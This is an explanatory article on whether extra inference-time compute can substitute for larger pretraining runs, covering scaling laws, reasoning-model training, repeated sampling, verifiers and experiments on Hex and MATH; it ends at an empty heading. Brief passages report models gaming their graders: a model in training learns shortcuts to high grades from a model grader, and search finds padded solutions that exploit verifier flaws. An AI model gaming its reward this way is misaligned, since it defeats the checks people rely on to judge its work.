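# Inference-time compute as a substitute for larger pretraining runs

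## Pretraining, reasoning models and the compute spent on each answer

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses to work on a task after training. For a language model, it grows with the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) the model writes before answering. Until about 2024, developers made language models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more text. Since then they have also trained models to write out long stretches of working before answering, and these models do better on many tasks when they write more. A developer can therefore get better answers by using more computation in training or on each task. The question is how far the computation used on each task can replace computation used in training.

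*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, divides a model's life into pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the model using example answers, human preferences and, for reasoning models, problems whose solutions a program can check. Deployment covers everything the finished model does for its users.

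Researchers count the cost of each stage in FLOP, single floating-point operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that a model with $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs about $2N$ FLOP to process one token and about $6N$ to train on one, because training adds a backward pass that costs twice as much as the forward pass. With these factors put into Forethought's formula, which leaves constants out, the lifetime compute of a model is roughly

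$$C \approx 6ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + 2N \cdot d \cdot I$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $d$ the number of questions users ask and $I$ the number of tokens per answer. Forethought's rough values for a model of GPT-4's class are $N = 10^{12}$, $D = 10^{13}$ and $I = 10^3$. Pretraining then takes about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and one answer about $2 \times 10^{15}$, so deployment overtakes pretraining only after some 30 billion answers. These are order-of-magnitude guesses (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), but the gap is so wide that the exact values hardly matter. Someone with a single hard question can multiply the compute spent on it by a million and still spend a tiny fraction of a training run. Someone who does the same for every customer cannot.

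### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. With the best split of compute between model size and data, the loss followed

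$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the researchers cut it into tokens. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, about a million, times the compute if the curve held that far. What impressed people was its regularity: the fit held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

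That regularity largely explains why progress looked so predictable. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by the same proportion, so if compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss falls by a constant percentage each year. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pretraining compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. With the 2020 exponent, that growth would lower loss by about 8 percent a year. Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss on other kinds of text fell roughly in step with loss on the kind they had trained on. However, they measured only prediction error, and their formula can't be used to convert a given loss into an exam score.

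Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes a floor that the loss approaches as compute increases. It treats the law as a "local empirical model" because the slope differs between experimental regimes.

Scaling up pretraining also increases the compute needed for each answer, because it produces larger models. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into model size, with ten times the compute going to about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this in 2022. Forethought reports that under their recipe, the same increase in compute means about three times the parameters and three times the data. Each answer then takes about three times as much compute. Training also needs three times as much good text, and Forethought suggests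 that a shortage of it may explain reports in late 2024 that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains.

### The o1 charts

The alternative to larger pretraining runs became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opens with two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Both charts plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for train-time compute and the other for test-time compute, and accuracy rises smoothly in both.

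Neither of OpenAI's two charts varies the amount of pretraining, although people often read them as comparing pretraining with inference. The train-time axis shows reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI also gave no compute figure for any point. The charts show that one model improved when it had more reinforcement learning, and also when it wrote for longer. That was new and important, but it doesn't establish how much more pretraining would have given the same improvement as the longer writing.

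### How developers make a reasoning model

OpenAI described its method only in outline. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company took an ordinary pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked.

1. The researchers drew 32 problems with known solutions, such as mathematics problems with a single result or programming tasks with test cases.
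2. The model wrote 16 separate responses to each problem. A template asked for the working first, between markers, and the answer after it.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against the tests, and added a reward for keeping to the format. Nothing graded the working.
4. The algorithm compared each response with its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 were right and all kept to the format, each right response came out at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6.
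5. The algorithm then changed the parameters to make the responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

Because of the fourth step, a problem that all 16 responses solve, or that none solves, teaches the model nothing about correctness. The method needs problems that the model already solves, but only some of the time, so it builds on abilities the model gained in pretraining.

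After 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a single attempt. Its responses grew longer throughout, although no reward depended on length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, came to include checking earlier steps and trying other approaches, though the researchers had not made either an explicit target of training. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages of training, partly because the first version mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

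The recipe depends on a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues say they lack a reliable verifier for tasks such as writing. When a second model does the grading, the model in training tends to find shortcuts that earn high grades, and the team ran only a few hundred steps of this training.

### Effort settings and agents

A given model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, easy or hard, so it has to produce more tokens to put more computation into a difficult problem. It does this in its chain of thought, where it writes an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and continues from there. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens per response, and charges for them as output even though users never see the text.

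By 2026 users could choose how much compute a model used for each answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe a similar control.

| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
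| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | low, medium, high | medium |

The effort level on Claude models controls the amount of writing only loosely. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it goes into the prompt as an instruction, and the model still writes more on hard problems than on easy ones at the same level. A separate parameter sets a strict token budget and cuts the model off when it runs out, sometimes before any answer has appeared, though the user still pays. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises that most of the improvement is already there at "high", and that "max" often adds little over "xhigh". Anthropic gives customers this advice without measurements, but it charges by the token and has no obvious reason to understate what more tokens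 achieve.

The effort level also affects agents, which are models that act through tools. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a request to run a program or search for something, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model reasons about the result before writing another request or stopping. On Claude models, a lower effort level means fewer tool calls as well as a shorter chain of thought. Anthropic recommends "xhigh" for jobs that run over 30 minutes with token budgets in the millions. At the rough figure of $2N$ FLOP per token, an agent that writes a million tokens with a trillion-parameter model uses $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which is a thousand times as much as the short answer above but a thirty-millionth of the pretraining run.

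### Three things called inference scaling

"Inference scaling" can mean having a model think longer about a task, having it make more attempts at the task, or serving more tasks. Effort settings and agent loops mostly do the first, which researchers call serial scaling.

Parallel scaling means giving the model several attempts at the same problem and then choosing an answer. OpenAI reported in its o1 announcement that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83 percent when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93 percent when a trained scoring model picked from 1,000. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent.

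The benefit of generating many answers depends heavily on how one is chosen. OpenAI tested a version of o1, trained further on programming, on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when test cases and a scoring model chose the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection beforehand, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. That result relied on the contest's grader to identify the best programs, and a user without a grader could not have told which of the 10,000 to keep.

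If ten times as many people use a model, the developer's inference compute rises about tenfold, but the answers don't improve. In the lifetime formula, this increases $d$, while longer reasoning and more attempts increase the tokens used per question. Only the increase per question can replace training, so one can't infer much about substitution from a developer's total inference compute without knowing how many tasks it covered.

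Developers also use inference during training. DeepSeek's recipe uses it to generate 16 responses per problem, and 10,400 steps of 512 responses come to about 5.3 million responses. Even if every response had run to its maximum length, they would total about 210 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion. Including the compute for both generating the responses and training on them, this stage probably took no more than a few percent of the pretraining compute.

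Forethought describes more ambitious versions, in which a developer runs a model at great length and trains the next model on the output. Training a model to reproduce the results of a stronger or slower system with less compute is called distillation. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way in 2017. A neural network guided a search through thousands of positions, the developers trained the network to predict the moves the search selected, and then they repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were then rated in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played at professional level, and search during play still added more than 2,000 points. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether language models can improve in the same way.

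Inference during training and inference at deployment differ in who pays and how often. The developer pays once for inference during training, so it counts as training compute, even though the hardware does the same work in both cases. Inference at deployment recurs with every task.

### What would count as substitution

Inference compute substitutes for training compute when a model trained with less compute matches a large model's score on a task by computing more per attempt or making more attempts. The extra compute per task must be stated. The exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

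With an illustrative exchange rate of 10 and the rough GPT-4-class figures above, the smaller model saves $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in training. It uses $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per answer, compared with $2 \times 10^{15}$ for the larger model. Because the smaller model has about a third of the parameters, it can generate about 32,000 tokens per answer with that compute, compared with 1,000 for the larger model. The extra compute per answer cancels the training saving after about 3 billion answers. A developer with a few valuable problems would therefore choose the smaller model, while one that expects to serve the general public might not.

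Most published comparisons do not meet this definition. On the AIME, GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, scored 9.3 percent with one attempt and 13.4 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4 percent with one. Making 64 times as many attempts therefore helped very little without reasoning training. These scores don't measure substitution, because OpenAI did not say how much compute it used to train either model.

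Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often does better than earlier Claude models at "xhigh". This would be the reverse of substituting inference for pretraining, since a newly trained model replaces inference compute. But Anthropic's guide gives no compute figures, and the gain could come from better data or methods as easily as from a larger training run.

The exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute also depends on the task. Forethought expects extra inference to help most where solutions can be checked objectively or where people need a long time, and much less on questions that people answer by intuition. A rate measured on competition mathematics may therefore greatly overstate how much extra inference helps with an essay.

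## Theory: how much training compute extra inference can replace

Training has to prepare a model for every question it may be asked, whereas inference works only on the question at hand. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) gave this as the reason one kind of compute can replace the other. Jones had trained programs to play the board game Hex and was surprised that the two traded off so easily, having thought of test-time compute as much cheaper. This explanation doesn't give the size of the trade. The size is easiest to work out first for a model that makes many attempts at the same task, because its results follow from a short formula.

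### What repeated attempts can buy

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With no further training, a model that succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 1$ percent has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 percent.

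The formula also shows how much inference compute can replace training compute, if one knows how much training improves a single attempt. Suppose ten times the pretraining compute raises $p$ from 1 to 5 percent. The smaller model then needs about five attempts to match one by the larger model. Each attempt uses about a third as much compute, because the smaller model has about a third of the parameters. Inference compute therefore rises by a factor of less than 2, a small increase for a tenfold saving in pretraining compute. But if the larger training run raises $p$ from 1 to 63 percent, the smaller model needs about 100 attempts and roughly 30 times the inference compute of the larger one.

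The analysis so far covers a single task. A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own $p$, and its score is the average pass@k over all of them. If the model can never solve half the tasks, the score can't exceed 50 percent at any $k$. For example, if a model has $p = 2$ percent on half the tasks and zero on the rest, its average success rate is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts now give a score of 43 percent instead of 63, and a million attempts give 50.

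Real benchmarks look more like the second case. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average success rate was 27 percent per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. Calculating from each problem's measured success rate gives only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Gemma-7B failed on largely the same problems.

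"Almost never" still leaves room for a great many attempts to help, and with enough of them the share of problems solved at least once reached 98 percent. Progress is slow because, after $k$ attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If the number of such problems shrinks as a power of $p$, the failure rate falls as a power of $k$:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \;\propto\; k^{-b}$$

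With $b = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts halves the failures. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found smooth gains of this general kind over four orders of magnitude of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. If every issue had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

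### Picking the right attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user has to hand in one answer, so benefiting from the extra attempts requires a verifier to choose among them. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how verifier errors affect accuracy. A model of about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems, and a verifier picked among them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy was 77.2 percent, equal to the pass@32 rate. Accuracy fell to 53.1 percent when 10 percent of the verifier's verdicts were flipped at random, and to 21.1 percent when 50 percent were flipped, which is no better than picking an answer at random. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the right format did just as badly.

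Iyengar derives a formula for this loss. Let the verifier accept a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. On each attempt, the chance of an accepted answer is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is right is

$$S_k = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the $k$ answers, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on $k$. More attempts can therefore raise the success rate toward that share but not above it.

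If the earlier model with $p = 1$ percent has a verifier that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 100, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, because the model produces 99 wrong answers for each right one. Success can therefore never exceed about 50 percent. After 100 attempts it is 44 percent, compared with 63 percent for a perfect verifier. Raising that limit to 90 percent would require a verifier that accepts only about one wrong answer in 900. A weak model therefore needs the strictest verifier on the tasks where it needs the most attempts.

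A weak model may therefore be unable to match a strong one, however much inference compute it uses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) states that no number of attempts closes the gap if the strong model is right on a single attempt more often than the weak model is right among the answers the verifier accepts. The paper tests this on short programming exercises, using a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. With a penalty for each faulty program submitted, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

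Most of that effect came from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would weaken it. It vanishes where $f$ is zero, as it is for a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. Elsewhere, taking a vote often works poorly. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, which happened on the MATH problems but not on GPQA's science questions. A vote among the answers themselves does no better. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vote's accuracy levelled off near 43 percent on the MATH problems, while the share of problems solved at least once kept rising to 98 percent.

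### Curves of equal performance

Repeated attempts are only one way to trade training compute against inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, compared several techniques. For each one, they collected published results, fitted a curve that predicts performance from training and inference compute, and drew lines through the combinations that perform equally well. They counted the trade along a line as efficient where the marginal exchange rate was below 6 to 1, and they called the length of that stretch the span.

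| Technique | Span in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Span in inference compute (orders of magnitude) | What it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | inference |
| Pruning (deleting parameters after training) | about 1 | about 1 | inference |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | either |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | training |
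| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | training |

The techniques in the first two rows don't help anyone who wants to avoid a large training run, because they use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for each answer. Every technique can also trade one kind of compute for the other only up to a limit, and the reason for that limit differs by technique.

Training a smaller model on more text reduces the error that comes from too little data, but not the error that comes from too few parameters. Once the second kind dominates, more text can't compensate for shrinking the model further. A model that is too large for its training budget sees too little text, so it performs worse and costs more to run.

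Pruning repeatedly removes the parameters with the smallest values and retrains the model. Removing a fifth of the remaining parameters each time until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. At the largest scale in the data, which came from image models, pruning could remove at most about 90% of the parameters.

In tree search, a program looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. It must examine at least one position, which sets a minimum on inference compute. Weak Hex programs could replace one order of magnitude of training compute with about 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Close to perfect play, this substitution was no longer possible because reaching that level required both.

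The verifier limits how much training compute repeated sampling can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson used results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. When the system could submit only 10 of its programs, performance flattened as samples increased, and 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace up to about one order of magnitude of training compute. With unlimited submissions, performance didn't flatten within the data, which explains the striking figures in the table's last row. Those figures deserve little weight, because Villalobos and Atkinson got them by extending the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and say they have low confidence in them. On an easier set of mathematics problems, success flattened even with unlimited tries.

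From all this, Villalobos and Atkinson drew a rule of thumb for models of GPT-4's generation. On most language tasks, a developer can cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by raising compute per answer by one to two. On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, they expected that cutting training compute by two orders of magnitude would take two to three more of inference compute. Where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, they expected that cutting it by three to four would take five to six. The rule doesn't cover tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme, where $p$ (as defined above) is near zero. Combining techniques that work differently can extend the range of the tradeoff, as combining model size and tree search did in Hex, but they did not expect any combination of known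 techniques to extend it past three or four orders of magnitude.

The rule doesn't cover long chains of thought, the most important technique today. The 2023 report gives no span for chain of thought because at the time users either asked for it or didn't, so there was no curve to fit. Reasoning models made its length adjustable about a year later. The figure of one to two orders of magnitude is therefore an informed guess based on board games, pruned image models and AlphaCode, and it could be too high or too low for reasoning models.

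### Training a model that will make many attempts

A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts can train it differently. The recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, often called Chinchilla after their model, uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the compute used to run the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes that compute and finds that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer, a practice known as overtraining. Many developers already do this. For example, Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter.

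Sardana and colleagues assumed one attempt per request. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, let the number of attempts vary as well. They call the results Train-to-Test scaling laws. Their basic formula takes the Chinchilla law for loss and adds a term for $k$ attempts:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

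$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the remaining constants come from fits to data. The loss is the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$, so it falls as pass@$k$ rises. Training compute is capped at $C_{\text{train}} = 6ND$ and inference compute at $C_{\text{inf}} = 2Nk$ per output token.

The best plan follows from what the two budgets do to $D$ and $k$. With both budgets fixed, a developer who chooses $N$ has also chosen $D = C_{\text{train}}/6N$ and $k = C_{\text{inf}}/2N$. Substituting these gives

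$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{\beta} + G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

A larger model lowers the second term but raises the third, because the same training budget then covers less text. The Chinchilla recipe balances these two terms. The last term is new and also rises with $N$, because the inference budget then covers fewer attempts. The balance therefore moves towards a smaller model, which must be trained on more text to use the same training budget.

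The additive form also limits how much training compute extra attempts can replace. As $k$ grows, only the $G$ term vanishes, but the errors from too few parameters and too little text remain. A smaller model can catch up only if its disadvantage on those two terms is less than $G$.

A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly. It assumes that the success rates on a benchmark's questions follow a Beta distribution, which can be bell-shaped or U-shaped, and that this distribution shifts as the model improves. The optimal amount of overtraining is even greater under this version than under the first.

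Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 model checkpoints with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They took 85 from an existing collection without heavily overtrained models and trained the other 21 themselves. When fitted to the 85 alone, the first version predicted the overtrained models with an average error of 2.8 percent, and the second with 8.4 percent. Both versions' predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

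The direct comparison is more convincing. Each model had the same training compute, $2.56 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and the same inference budget of $2 \times 10^9$ FLOP per token. That budget allows about 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters and two by one with 455 million. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the smaller model scored 49.9 percent and the larger, the best of the Chinchilla-style models, scored 27.3 percent. By the $6ND$ formula, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 20. An overtrained model scored highest on all eight tasks, though some scores were tiny, such as 0.14 against 0.07 percent on a set of elementary science questions. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the best degree of overtraining became less extreme, which fits earlier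 evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

I would not carry these numbers over to frontier models, and the direction only with care.

Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to $10^{25}$ FLOP, almost 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving, but that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overstate the benefit of the extra text. A frontier developer might also lack the text. By Forethought's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model, a model a tenth of the size would need $10^{14}$ tokens, ten times as many, to use the same training compute. The inference formula counts only one token per attempt, though a reasoning model may write tens of thousands, and pass@k assumes a perfect verifier.

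The added term also has the same exponent $\gamma$ for every model, which assumes that training doesn't affect how quickly further attempts reduce failures. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, argues that it does. In a simplified, exactly solvable model (a linear predictor with noisy targets), more training data makes the failure rate fall faster with each further attempt, until the slope reaches a limit set by how many tasks are inherently hard. Levi recommends using compute for training until the slope is near that limit, and for attempts afterwards. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result, also in a solvable model. Extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the verifier is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

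### When the smaller model is cheaper

Whether substitution saves compute overall depends on how much work the model will do. Compare a small model with one that has $M$ times as many parameters, trained on the same text. Let $X$ be the small model's pretraining compute and $Y$ the compute it would use to answer every question it ever receives, at ordinary length. The larger model costs $M$ times as much on both counts, or $MX + MY$. If the small model writes $k$ times as many tokens per question, it costs $X + kY$. Setting the two totals equal gives

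$$k = M + \frac{M-1}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{Y}{X}$$

$R$ is the ratio of inference compute to pretraining compute. Processing a token in training takes three times as much compute as in inference, so $R$ is a third of the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens.

With $M = 14$ and $R = 0.1$, the small model can generate 144 times as many tokens as the larger one before it uses more total compute. With $R = 20$, the figure is about 15, barely more than the 14 it gets because each of its tokens takes one-fourteenth of the compute. The training saving is spread over so many questions that it adds almost nothing.

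If $p = 1$ percent and the verifier is perfect, pass@k is 76 percent for 144 attempts and 14 percent for 15. The larger model is therefore the better choice only if its single-attempt success rate exceeds 76 percent in the lightly used case, or 14 percent in the heavily used case.

The rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson gives an estimate of how much training compute extra inference can replace. The next table keeps Forethought's rough GPT-4-class figures and extends the earlier break-even of about 3 billion answers to worse exchange rates and larger cuts in training compute.

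| Cut in training compute | Rise in compute per answer | Answers until the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 3 billion |
| 10 times | 100 times | 270 million |
| 100 times | 1,000 times | 30 million |
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 30,000 |

A popular chatbot would pass the figures in the lower rows within days, but a laboratory working through a few hundred hard problems would never reach any of them.

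Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer who can choose freely how much to train should use about as much compute for training as for inference to minimize the total. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP ($10^{21}$ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times the training compute would allow a tenth of the inference compute at the same quality. Making that trade would bring each to 10 zettaFLOP and reduce the total from 101 to 20.

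Suppose that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires $x$ orders of magnitude more inference compute to maintain performance. Then, starting from training compute $T$ and total inference compute $I$, every pair $(10^{-t}\,T,\ 10^{xt}\,I)$ performs equally well. If $(T, I)$ is the pair with the lowest total compute, a small change in $t$ leaves the total unchanged to first order, so $T = xI$. With $x$ between 1 and 2, as the rule of thumb suggests, training should take between a half and two thirds of the total. Training and inference compute would differ by more than an order of magnitude only if $x$ were above 10 or below 0.1, far from any value in the 2023 table.

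How well actual spending fits the argument depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at \$3 billion for training compute and \$1.8 billion for inference, a ratio of 1.7. But it also estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released took only about \$500 million, with the rest of the research budget going to experiments, synthetic data and other work. If only those final runs count as training, inference cost more than three times as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument also stops working once a developer has used up the known ways to make inference cheaper.

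A later analysis from Epoch AI models total output as proportional to $I \cdot T^{c}$, with $c$ around 1 and very uncertain, which makes the exchange rate $10^{c}$. Doubling $I$ then doubles output. That is reasonable when the extra compute serves twice as many tasks, but pass@k results show that it fails when the compute goes into one task. The formula describes a company's whole business and can't be used to predict what a user gains by spending more on a single question.

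For a company with many customers, the cheapest plan is to train heavily and keep each answer short. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to do this with the models they sell, and to reserve the more expensive and capable way of running them for internal use, such as their own AI research, or for a few outside customers.

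## Experiments that set a smaller model with more computation against a larger one

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated exchange rates between training and inference compute by fitting curves to results that others had published for other purposes. Researchers can also measure the tradeoff directly. They take two finished models, one trained with far more compute than the other, and increase the smaller model's computation per task until its score matches the larger model's or stops rising. Neither model changes, so any improvement must come from the extra computation.

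### Hex

The cleanest experiment of this kind is still an early one, from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The networks learned through AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves a program only by having it play itself. They ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with a perfect player as the fixed reference point for the ratings.

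During training, every program searched a tree of 64 positions before each move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions without changing the networks. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times more compute per move to play at the same strength. That is less than the roughly 40 times more that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for weak Hex programs.

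*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses the Hex data and explains why the result is causal. Every program trained with the same size of search, so the differences between search sizes come entirely from computation at play time. Hex also avoids two complications that affect language models, because the rules determine the winner and no program learned from a stronger one. It is less clear how far the rate of exchange between training and play-time compute applies to other tasks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites Jones for the exchange between the two kinds of compute.

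### Snell and colleagues on competition mathematics

The experiment that framed this comparison for language models came out in August 2024, a month before o1. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using extra compute with PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, on 500 test questions from the MATH benchmark. They chose MATH because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in reasoning from it.

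The first was revision. Asking an ordinary model to correct its own answers mostly fails on reasoning problems, so the team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S\* on examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The tuned model then wrote a chain of answers to each question, using its latest four attempts as context. Accuracy rose gradually along the chain, even beyond the four revisions in the training examples. But the model also changed about 38 percent of its right answers to wrong ones at the next revision, probably because it had never been trained to keep a right answer. A majority vote or a trained verifier therefore chose among all the answers in the chain.

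The other method was search guided by a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution as well as the end. To train it, the team had PaLM 2-S\* finish each partial solution 16 times and used the share of correct results as the score for the step. In best-of-N, the simplest use of this verifier, the model writes N complete solutions and the verifier's scores are used to choose between them. Beam search starts with many versions of the first step, keeps the quarter with the best verifier scores, has the model write four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete.

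Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. On easy questions, more beam search lowered accuracy because it began to find solutions that scored well but were wrong, such as ones padded with repetitive steps at the end or only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which scores each step only after generating several more, was the most thorough method but generally did worst. This is a worse form of the verifier problem from the theory, because optimising against a flawed verifier favours solutions that exploit its flaws.

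No single method was best for every question, so Snell and colleagues chose the method by difficulty. They had the model answer each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share it got right. For each group, they found the best method on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The model did best on easy questions when it spent the whole budget on one chain of revisions, and on harder ones when it used a mixture of chains and independent attempts. This way, it could match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance 64 answers instead of 256.

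Sorting questions by difficulty using the verifier's scores, without an answer key, worked about as well except at high budgets. But both methods require 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest budget in the search experiments, and Snell and colleagues did not count that computation. The fourfold saving therefore assumes that estimating difficulty takes no computation.

### The model 14 times larger

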